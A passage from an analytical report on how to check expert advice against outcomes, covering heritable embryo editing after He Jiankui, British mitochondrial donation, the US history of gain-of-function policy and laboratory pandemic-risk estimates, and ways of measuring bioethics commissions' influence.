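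A flat "no" from the academies probably would not have stopped him, since he went ahead despite existing Chinese rules. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences (2018) lists four sets of rules that he violated, the oldest from 2003, and says that the government prohibits genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. If the ethics signatures were forged, he may not have needed the report to persuade any reviewers either. The report gave him a justification, but there is no good evidence that it gave him the idea or the opportunity.

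The stronger criticism is that nobody was responsible for applying the conditions. The committee wrote that trials should go ahead only within a regulatory framework, and several of its conditions, such as reliable oversight and public reassessment, require institutions that no scientist can supply. He Jiankui treated the conditions as a checklist he could complete himself. The committee thought that the conditions, if "properly implemented", might prevent the harms that opponents feared. No country has run a trial under them, so that claim has not been tested.

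### Prosecution and new reports

In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for the illegal practice of medicine, according to *Human genome editing*. Two embryologists who had worked with him received lighter sentences, and all three pleaded guilty. They were charged with a general offense because China had no specific crime of starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo until 2021.

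Scientists' organisations condemned He but did not go back to ruling out heritable editing altogether. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit said the risks were still too great for trials, but that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* contrasts this with a call in *Nature* for a moratorium. The call's signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the scientists who developed CRISPR. Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, opposed an outright ban, telling NPR that it would cast a "huge dark cloud over the science" (Michigan Public, 2018).

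*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), from the National Academy of Medicine, the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society, set out the pathway. A commission with members from ten countries wrote it, mainly to settle the scientific requirements. The commission said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and to couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own by other means. It did not say whether a country should ever allow heritable editing.

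The commission found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell of an edited embryo before transfer. An editing tool may change some cells and miss others, or change them in different ways, which leaves a mixture called a *mosaic*. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If one cell in ten has a harmful edit and the clinic tests five cells chosen at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A real test may be less reliable, because the cells usually come from the outer layer, which forms the placenta.

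The need for editing also proved small. When two healthy carriers of a recessive disease have IVF, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting it. The chance that five embryos all inherit it is about one in a thousand, so screening will normally find a healthy one. Screening cannot help if both parents have the disease, since every embryo will inherit it. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 diseases which found that editing might benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year where screening is useless. The 2020 commission estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands of couples certain to pass on sickle-cell disease.

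Given these numbers, companies must choose between a tiny medical market and a much larger one that the commission did not endorse. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises one of the companies, would start with the rare cases and then help patients who produce only two or three embryos. The tool works best very early, before a clinic can tell which embryos are affected, so this would mean editing healthy embryos too.

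### The call for a moratorium, and the companies

The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, repeated that heritable editing had not been shown to be safe and that the public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, a call that the blog *Human Possibilities* says "has no teeth". The legal scholar Kerry Macintosh objects that a moratorium would reinforce people's bias towards the status quo and their bad memories of He Jiankui's experiment, making consensus harder to reach even on correcting dangerous mutations. According to BioEdge (2025), Macintosh would rely on experts and regulators instead, but regulators in the United States are not allowed to consider heritable editing.

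Within months, several American companies had announced plans to edit embryos. Their record so far is poor:

| Company | Aim | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics | Correcting disease genes in embryos | Stopped work at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders |
| Bootstrap Bio | Disease prevention, with interest in height and intelligence | Closed in late 2025 |
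| Preventive | Research on whether editing can safely prevent disease | Active in May 2026; has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates |
| Origin Genomics | Editing disease genes, and mitochondrial donation | Founded in March 2026; testing its method on cells in September |

Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, later started Origin. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes germline editing, traces this move in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, names Preventive and Origin as the two companies pursuing that goal. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, says Origin now aims to prove that the benefits of its technique outweigh the risks. No company is known to have started a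 pregnancy with an edited embryo.

People in this debate have made forecasts precise enough to score later. At a meeting in California in June 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream said that with good funding "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months, or by June 2027. Amato thought that month that the technology was three to five years from use in patients, which means 2028 to 2030. The three bodies that called for the moratorium expected the necessary research to take "much more than a decade", which means some time after 2035. A single birth would settle only Berry's forecast, because the other two were about when editing would be ready, and He Jiankui has shown that someone can produce a child long before that.

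The research has advanced faster than the companies. On 1 June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University released results on base editing in human embryos. Base editing changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, so fewer repairs go wrong. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the group changed two genes with fairly high efficiency but cautioned that this did not make the method ready for clinical use. The stem-cell biologist Knoepfler (2026) responded in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* by calling for a temporary moratorium. A researcher quoted in Scientific American worries that people will combine Egli's results with the absence of reported problems in He's twins and conclude that editing is safe. The twins are very weak evidence of safety, because there are only two of them and nobody outside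 China has examined their medical records.

Governments and ethicists have not agreed on a rule either. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that South Africa's research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patients' advocates objected, and that the council began a wider consultation in October 2026. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan dispute the first of the old reasons for the line, arguing in work described in *Reversible Germline Editing Framework* (2026) that the case for a ban is weaker if scientists can make an edit reversible. Reversibility would help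 later generations more than the first child, who might already have suffered the harm.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has meanwhile allowed one kind of heritable change. Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in them can cause fatal diseases of the brain, heart and muscles. In the British method, doctors fertilise both the patient's egg and a donor's, remove the nuclear DNA from each, and put the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor, though a few of the mother's mitochondria usually travel with the nuclear DNA.

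The Nuffield Council judged mitochondrial donation in June 2012, before any clinic had tried it to prevent disease. It accepted that this was a form of germline therapy, since daughters would pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children. It concluded that families could ethically use the technique once researchers had shown it to be acceptably safe and effective, provided that the families had good information and support and that doctors followed the children for a long time.

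The British government acted on the advice in stages. The regulator, the HFEA, had expert panels review the science several times and consulted the public. Ministers said the procedure altered the germline but was not "genetic modification", a term they had defined to cover only nuclear DNA. Critics found this evasive, with some reason. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. A clinic needs a licence for the technique and then separate approval for each patient. Before approving a case, the HFEA must find a particular risk of faulty mitochondria and a significant risk of serious disease. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017.

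The Newcastle team published its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. By then the HFEA had approved 35 patients for the procedure. Of the 22 who had begun it, seven had given birth to eight babies, including a pair of identical twins, and one was still pregnant. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%. Symptoms usually appear only at much higher levels, often above 60% or 80%. All eight were healthy at birth. One later needed treatment for high blood fats and a disturbed heart rhythm, and another had seizures that stopped. The doctors did not think the mitochondria were the likely cause of either problem.

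Eight children are too few to exclude a fairly common failure. If one conception in ten led to a dangerous level of faulty DNA, the chance of seeing none in seven (counting the twins as one) would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Carried-over mitochondria can multiply, which is a reason for some concern. In a Greek trial that used a similar technique for infertility, six children were born, and one inherited 30 to 60% of their mitochondrial DNA from the mother. The mothers in that trial had healthy mitochondria, so the child was in no danger, but the same result in a Newcastle family could have been serious.

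The Council's safety condition is therefore partly satisfied, and British law still follows its verdict on the ethics. The warning that mitochondrial donation would soon lead to edited children has not come true in Britain, where it is still a crime to put an embryo with edited nuclear DNA into a woman. Demand for mitochondrial donation has been lower than supporters implied. Newcastle researchers estimated in 2015 that about 150 British births a year were to women at risk of passing on these diseases, but many of these women have mild disease or can use embryo screening.

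### Who decides whether the conditions are met

Both He Jiankui and the Newcastle doctors worked after an advisory body had given conditional approval. In Newcastle, a regulator decided whether each patient met the conditions, and the doctors could have gone to prison for proceeding without its approval. The team also applied the 2017 report's first condition, the absence of a reasonable alternative, by offering embryo testing to women for whom it could work. 39 women had that treatment, and 18 babies were born.

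The comparison is unfair in some ways. Mitochondrial donation replaces a whole set of genes with one that has already worked in the donor, while editing risks introducing new errors. The Newcastle doctors were also trying to obey the law, whereas He Jiankui was not, and a licensing system can do little about a scientist who never applies for a licence.

A birth in 2016 is a better comparison because the technique was nearly the same. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, treated a woman who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. He created the embryos in New York and transferred one in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". She had a boy with about 2% to 9% faulty mitochondrial DNA in his tissues. That is within the Newcastle range, although five of the eight babies there had no detectable faulty DNA. The parents declined further testing unless he became ill, so doctors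 could not track whether those levels rose. The FDA later told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure. Clinics in Ukraine went on to sell a similar treatment for infertility, a use that British law does not allow.

These births are too few to show whether licensing made the procedure itself safer for the child. Licensing restricted the technique to patients with a strong reason to use it, and it made follow-up much more likely. It was also slow. Ten years passed between the vote in Parliament and the published results, and for much of that time the clinic and the HFEA told the public little about how the patients had fared. Some women will have become too old for treatment while they waited.

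The United States has conditions for heritable genetic change but has forbidden its regulator to apply them. In 2016 an academies committee advised that trials of mitochondrial donation could begin with male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. The bar on FDA review stopped both these trials and embryo editing. The bill for the 2027 budget year would keep the bar, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of expert bodies on embryo research, thinks the bar has "held a line" while people discuss what they want. But Zhang's patient went abroad because of it, and companies have discussed going to Honduras and the Emirates.

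Origin Genomics intends to offer mitochondrial donation in the United States if legislation allows it. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients have treatments the FDA has not approved, as a way around the federal restrictions. If that worked, American clinics could offer the technique without the patient-by-patient approval that the HFEA requires in Britain.

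## Checking the advice on gain-of-function research

An altered virus that escaped from a laboratory could kill people on every continent, whereas a badly edited embryo harms one child and perhaps that child's descendants. American advisers have been weighing the danger of such a virus against the benefits of the research since 2011, and the government has rewritten its rules several times. Nobody has proved that a gain-of-function experiment ever caused an outbreak, so there is no outcome to check the most important forecasts against.

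### Two papers on bird flu

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two unpublished papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded both teams. The United States then had no general policy on work that might create a pandemic virus, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

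In December 2011 the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous and that the members worried mainly about weapons and secondarily about accidents. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

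The board reviewed revised versions of the papers on 29 and 30 March 2012 and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations might help officials spot dangerous strains and choose strains for vaccines. Members also feared that other countries would stop cooperating on influenza if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information.

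The six dissenters read the same manuscript as the majority but disagreed with them about what it showed. They thought Fouchier's viruses were about as dangerous as the original strain and that the paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature, officials might watch for the wrong mutations, and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible influenza before it had spread.

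Both papers were in print by June 2012. Fouchier reported that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died, which supports the majority on that point. No one is known to have misused either paper. This is only weak evidence against the dissenters, because they said the paper would make misuse possible, and people may never attempt something they could do.

### A pause after laboratory accidents

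In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, set seven conditions for funding similar work on H5N1. The first was that the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. If a virus would never appear outside the laboratory, studying it protects almost nobody, and the research becomes the most likely source of an outbreak.

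In 2014, US government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead. Someone found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier. H5N1 had contaminated samples of a much milder bird flu. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they happened at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which should have had some of the best procedures in the country.

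Scientists drew opposite conclusions. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, held that the work was safe and essential, and that its unpredictable results made such assessments hard to do accurately.

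On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. An agency head could make an exception for work urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, which HHS took more than three years to produce.

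### One in a thousand, or one in 33 billion?

Two months into the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk in the journal *mBio*. They reasoned in four steps:

1. American high-containment laboratories that handled listed pathogens had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year.
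2. Models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that nobody could contain.
3. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of a pandemic of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
4. Multiplying again by the number of people a pandemic might kill gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The low figure in the last step comes from a 0.01% chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, roughly the scale of COVID-19. The high figure comes from a 0.1% chance of one that kills 1.4 billion, which would require a third of humanity to catch a virus that killed 60% of those infected. The expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year is an average over 9,999 laboratory-years without a pandemic and one with a pandemic that kills 20 million.

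Fouchier replied in 2015 that work in his own laboratory should cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a risk 3 million to 33 million times lower than the estimate he was answering. He objected that the four infections involved bacteria or fungi, and that no worker in the records had caught a virus. He also argued that the average laboratory was a poor guide to his own, which had extra containment, vaccinated its staff, and had antiviral drugs and quarantine ready for any exposure.

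The first objection makes little difference. If nobody catches a virus in 2,000 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence, and higher if only some of those laboratories worked on viruses. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from the safeguards. To get from one in a thousand to one in 33 billion, a laboratory would need seven or eight extra safeguards that fail independently, each only one time in ten. But one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. In the 2014 contamination, the people handling the samples thought they had a mild strain, so they had no reason to take drugs or go into quarantine.

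Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is also uncertain. It is based on only four infections, so the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.5%, and none of the four workers infected anyone else. A very careful laboratory might be a hundred times safer than average, but even for one a hundred times safer than their lowest estimate, Fouchier's figure would be too low by a factor of about 30,000.

Whether the research is worthwhile depends largely on the size of this gap. Suppose that a natural influenza pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year and would kill as many people as one from a laboratory. To be worth the risk, a year of work in one laboratory must prevent 1% to 10% of the deaths expected from natural pandemics that year on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, but only three in a billion on Fouchier's. Knowledge can stay useful for decades, which makes the test easier to pass, but it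 would have to stay useful for a very long time to close a gap this large.

The government paid a company, Gryphon Scientific, to do the assessment that the Cambridge Working Group had wanted. Gryphon's April 2016 report ran to about a thousand pages and did not settle the argument. Gryphon compared altered viruses with the natural ones that laboratories already handle, and found that a few kinds of experiment could add a great deal of risk while most added little. It did not estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

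### Four projects in seven years

In May 2016 the NSABB recommended extra review for the small class of experiments that could be expected to produce a pathogen that was probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. This applied whichever pathogen the researchers started with. The board kept the requirement that the pathogen could arise naturally. It added that the work must be ethically justifiable and that the potential benefits must justify the risks. Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replies that a review held before the experiment has to rely on expectations.

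The White House adopted most of this advice in January 2017, and HHS put it into effect that December, ending the pause for its own agencies. One important difference was that the White House rules exempted surveillance and vaccine development, while the board had said only that such work would not usually need review.

HHS has reviewed four projects under the 2017 framework. It approved the first two, in 2018, with changes to reduce the risk or increase the benefit. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third, submitted in 2019, and rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein reports that people who helped draw up the policy were surprised that so few projects were reviewed.

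The small number of reviews could mean that the dangerous experiments are rare or that the system misses them. In a survey Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. If even a quarter of the 63 were right and worked at separate institutions, about 16 institutions were doing work that should have gone to HHS. HHS depended on researchers and funding agencies to refer projects, so it had no independent way to find out whether any were missed.

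### The origin of COVID-19

The pandemic made the choice of which projects to review a political issue. COVID-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, where NIH had funded work at a leading coronavirus laboratory. The work combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice with a human receptor. NIH had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered it. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had paid for the work, denied this. Paul was using the term to mean research that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci was using it to mean research that required review by HHS.

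Many virologists think the virus passed from bats through another animal to people at a Wuhan market. Earlier pandemics of animal origin mostly began this way, many of the first known cases were near the market, and traders there sold susceptible animals. Supporters of a laboratory origin point to the institute's collection of related viruses, its experiments, and China's refusal to share records. NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different to have become the pandemic virus, but this does not rule out other work at the institute as the source.

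Official bodies have not agreed either:

| Body | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-led mission to Wuhan | 2021 | Inconclusive |
| US intelligence agencies | June 2023 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection; the FBI and the Energy Department leaned towards a laboratory |
| House subcommittee on the pandemic | December 2024 | Laboratory or research accident most likely |
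| CIA | January 2025 | Laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence |
| WHO's advisory group on new pathogens | June 2025 | Available evidence favours animals, but a laboratory accident remains possible because China withheld data |

The last of these bodies, a WHO panel on pathogen origins, began with 26 scientists. Their task included examining the hypothesis of a laboratory origin, which the first mission had left open, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO names 26 scientists to new panel on pathogen origins*. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the views of eight experts in *High Risk Research*. One thought that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". The other seven could not name any outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one of them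 thought a laboratory accident was possible.

Even proof of a laboratory origin would not be enough to score the earlier forecasts. A worker might have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats, which would be a research accident but not a gain-of-function accident. In 2023 most of the American agencies, including some that suspected a laboratory, thought nobody had engineered the virus. Fouchier's estimate was for influenza research in his own building, so an accident in Wuhan would not directly refute it, but it would be strong evidence against the claim that modern laboratories in general are that safe. Until the origin is settled, a scorer should mark forecasts about laboratory pandemics "undecided" rather than score them by whichever theory seems more likely.

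### Wider rules, then a ban

Whatever its origin, COVID-19 exposed a flaw in the 2017 definition. The virus spread very easily but killed only a small share of those infected, so an experiment expected to produce a similar virus might not have counted as creating a "highly virulent" pathogen. In March 2023 the NSABB recommended covering pathogens that were moderately transmissible and moderately virulent if they could severely threaten public health or national security. It also recommended ending the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. In an audit published the same year, GAO asked HHS to define its terms more consistently and to tell the public who carried out the reviews and how they applied the criteria. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

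The White House accepted much of the board's advice in a policy of May 2024, due to take effect a year later. To Epstein's surprise, the policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, so a researcher could argue that a virus with no realistic chance of arising in nature was still worth making for basic knowledge. The benefits still had to justify the risks, but Epstein worries that hopes of unknown future benefits could be used to justify almost any risk.

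On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to begin, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and told his science office to replace the policy within 120 days. NIH applied the order in June. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers any work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable.

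The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding where earlier policies had required review. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Research is ineligible for funding if it carries a substantial risk of any of these outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". An independent body must review borderline projects, mainly to confirm that they fall outside the ban. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

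| Rule | Research covered | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | Creating pathogens likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | 4 reviewed in seven years |
| 2024 policy | As above, but moderately severe disease is enough, with no exemption for vaccine work | No figure; overtaken by the 2025 order |
| 2025 order, as NIH applied it | Making any disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible | 40 paused |
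| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, if the consequences could be serious | Not yet known |

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the 2026 policy could prove too lax or too strict, because so much depends on how officials apply it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of regulation also worry about its vague wording. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the society argues for spending on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that might help detect and treat disease.

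The ban was not fully in operation by late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage (until 17 November) and 180 days in another (until 16 January 2027). In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for NIH's guidance, and projects that NIH had already identified remained paused. The ban covers only federally funded work. Institutions that take federal money must report similar research paid for by others, but the government would need a new law to stop all private projects. A Senate committee approved the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a permanent board to oversee federally funded high-risk research.

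### Did the promised benefits arrive?

The strongest evidence of benefit is what scientists learned. The 2012 papers showed that H5N1 could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, which had been uncertain. In 2015, four years before COVID-19 appeared, another team showed that a virus carrying the spike protein of a bat coronavirus could infect human airway cells. Seven of GAO's eight experts said this kind of research had advanced knowledge, although one of the seven called the advances incremental.

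It is much less clear that the knowledge protected anyone. GAO's experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One supporter said the research had allowed scientists to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells and test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent said companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, so they do not need laboratories to create new threats. A 2023 article that GAO reviewed found that earlier experiments on bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug.

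Part of this disagreement concerns what counts as a benefit. A finding can help a vaccine designer ten years later without any clear record of the connection, and few discoveries in basic biology would pass a test that requires a direct link. But supporters of the 2012 papers promised a more specific benefit, better surveillance of H5N1. That promise could be tested when H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024. GAO counts 41 human cases linked to dairy herds by December 2025. Researchers do examine these viruses for mutations that might help them spread between people, as the majority hoped. But H5N1 had probably been in the cattle for several months before anyone identified it, which supports the dissenters' view that the main weakness was in detection.

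A scorer could settle more of this by asking officials which specific decisions, such as choosing a vaccine strain or quarantining a farm, they would have made differently without the 2012 papers. A long list of such decisions, which supporters of the research have had 14 years to compile, would be good evidence for the majority.

### Why the forecasts of catastrophe have no score

Researchers could check Biggers's forecast about IVF because there were many children to examine. Forecasts about pandemics that start in laboratories are harder to check because such a pandemic has happened at most once. If ten laboratories do this work for ten years, the chance of a pandemic over the decade is between 1% and 10% on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. Both they and Fouchier would therefore expect no pandemic in that time.

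Rejecting a risk of 0.1% per laboratory-year by the usual statistical standard would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, and rejecting 0.01% would take about 30,000. With ten laboratories at work, that is 300 to 3,000 years, so no realistic period of safety can discredit the higher estimate. The American ban makes the wait longer because it reduces the number of laboratories doing the work. A single proven pandemic from a laboratory like Fouchier's would be enough to discredit his lower estimate.

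The Brier score does not help either, because overconfident forecasters score slightly better in every year without a pandemic. Someone who gave a pandemic a 0.1% chance that year scores 0.000002, while someone who called it impossible scores a perfect 0.

The forecasts about smaller matters are easier to score:

| Claim | Who made it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier's paper would enable misuse soon | NSABB minority, 2012 | Undecided: no known attempt |
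| Other laboratories would consider similar experiments | NSABB, 2012 | Borne out |
| The findings may improve surveillance and vaccine planning | NSABB majority, 2012 | Too vague to check |
| The benefits would probably not be fully realised in the near term | NSABB minority, 2012 | Borne out |
| A pandemic has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014 | Undecided |
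| A pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years | Fouchier, 2015 | Undecided |

### What a scorer can check instead

A laboratory accident causes a pandemic only through a chain of smaller failures, and some of these are common enough to count, so part of a risk estimate can be checked without waiting for a pandemic. The first step in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is a 0.2% chance of a staff infection per laboratory-year. At that rate, a hundred laboratories would have about three infections in 15 years. If they had none, that would suggest the 0.2% figure is too high, and if they had ten, that it is too low.

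Such a count depends on how completely accidents are reported. NIH's current rules give institutions thirty days to report significant accidents and require immediate notice of exposures in high-containment laboratories, but they cover only work with altered or synthetic genetic material. NIH (2026) describes a draft that would extend the rules to unmodified human pathogens and require a report of any incident in a high-containment laboratory, including a possible exposure. The comment period closed in October 2026. If NIH adopts the draft, the number of reported accidents will probably rise even if laboratories become safer, so a scorer should not compare totals from before and after the change.

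NIH ruled that the work under the Wuhan grant needed no special review, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, the American organisation in charge of the grant, had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one altered virus became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. Gene therapy researchers had mostly ignored a similar rule before Jesse Gelsinger's death, so NIH already had reason to doubt that researchers would comply with such a condition without enforcement.

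To turn an accident count into a rate, a scorer also needs to know how many laboratories do the work and for how long. GAO has repeatedly asked for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones. The government had not created one by December 2025. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving the agents covered by an older policy on research that could be misused, but it had not regularly published this information.

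The number of reviews is informative only if we also know how many projects should have been reviewed. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must declare in writing whether their work might fall under the ban, and the new review body may audit up to a quarter of those who say it does not. If the body examines a random sample of 200 such declarations and finds that ten are wrong, about 5% of the rest are probably wrong too. Nobody could make this calculation for the 2017 framework, which is why its four reviews are so hard to interpret. The new body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, but the policy does not require that report to include the audit results.

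## How to tell whether the advice changed the outcome

The Ethics Advisory Board was right that IVF clinics would soon spread, but no Secretary of HEW ever acted on its report. A scorer therefore has to measure accuracy and influence separately. To measure influence, the scorer first finds out what officials did after a report appeared. The scorer then has the harder task of working out whether they would have done the same without it.

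### What counts as success

Gray warned that a commission's "success" depends on who is judging. A report that breaks a political deadlock pleases one side and dismays the other. In *Defining Death* (1981), the President's Commission proposed a legal definition of death that covered patients whose brains had stopped working. Most states adopted it, but a decade later some of the commission's staff still thought parts of the argument were incoherent.

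The answer also depends on when someone asks. An American commission on the cost of medical care finished its work in 1932 without getting any legislation passed, but health-policy specialists were still discussing it sixty years later. Gray's 1993 survey came nine years before the leukaemia cases that bore out the main warning in *Splicing Life*.

Gray measured influence by searching databases for citations of each report and by asking former members and staff which reports had a critical impact on public policy. Fourteen people from the President's Commission replied. The table shows four of the commission's ten reports.

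| Report | Court cases | Federal Register | Medical journals | Law reviews | Respondents who saw a critical impact on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | 36 | 5 | Over 100 | 71 | 12 |
| *Defining Death* | 7 | 0 | 50 | 13 | 13 |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* | 0 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *Splicing Life* | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 3 |

The two measures often give different results. *Protecting Human Subjects* has by far the most citations in the Federal Register, where agencies announce their rules, but all 37 come from one uncontroversial recommendation, that every agency should use the same rules for research on people. *Defining Death* has few court citations because it worked mainly through state legislatures, which Gray's databases did not cover. The search of medical journals mostly covered titles and abstracts, so the zero for *Splicing Life* doesn't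 mean doctors ignored it. The respondents were rating their own work.

Gray also found a pattern in the failures. Congress had also assigned the National Commission several topics that had little to do with research on human subjects. No member cared much about them, and one former staff member said the reports "sank like a rock". By contrast, the President's Commission itself chose the subject of its most influential report, life-sustaining treatment.

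### Counting what officials adopted

Another method is to check who responded to each recommendation. Eiseman (2003) did this in *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission*, a study for the research institute RAND. The commission, best known for its 1997 report on cloning, had sent the White House six reports containing 120 recommendations. Eiseman traced the responses of the president, Congress, federal agencies, professional societies and foundations, other countries and international organisations.

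Congress passed no law based on the recommendations, according to the publisher's summary on the website of CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre. But the agencies that fund much of the federal research on human subjects, especially NIH, adopted several of them and issued guidelines. Eiseman prepared the study for the commission itself, which had an interest in a good result, though the finding that no legislation followed does not flatter the commission.

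An NIH guideline can change what thousands of researchers do without a vote in Congress, so calling this commission a failure based on statutes alone would be too harsh. A simple adoption rate is also flawed, because it gives a request for a national ban the same weight as a request for a clearer consent form. Anyone using a rate should decide which recommendations matter most before looking up what happened to them.

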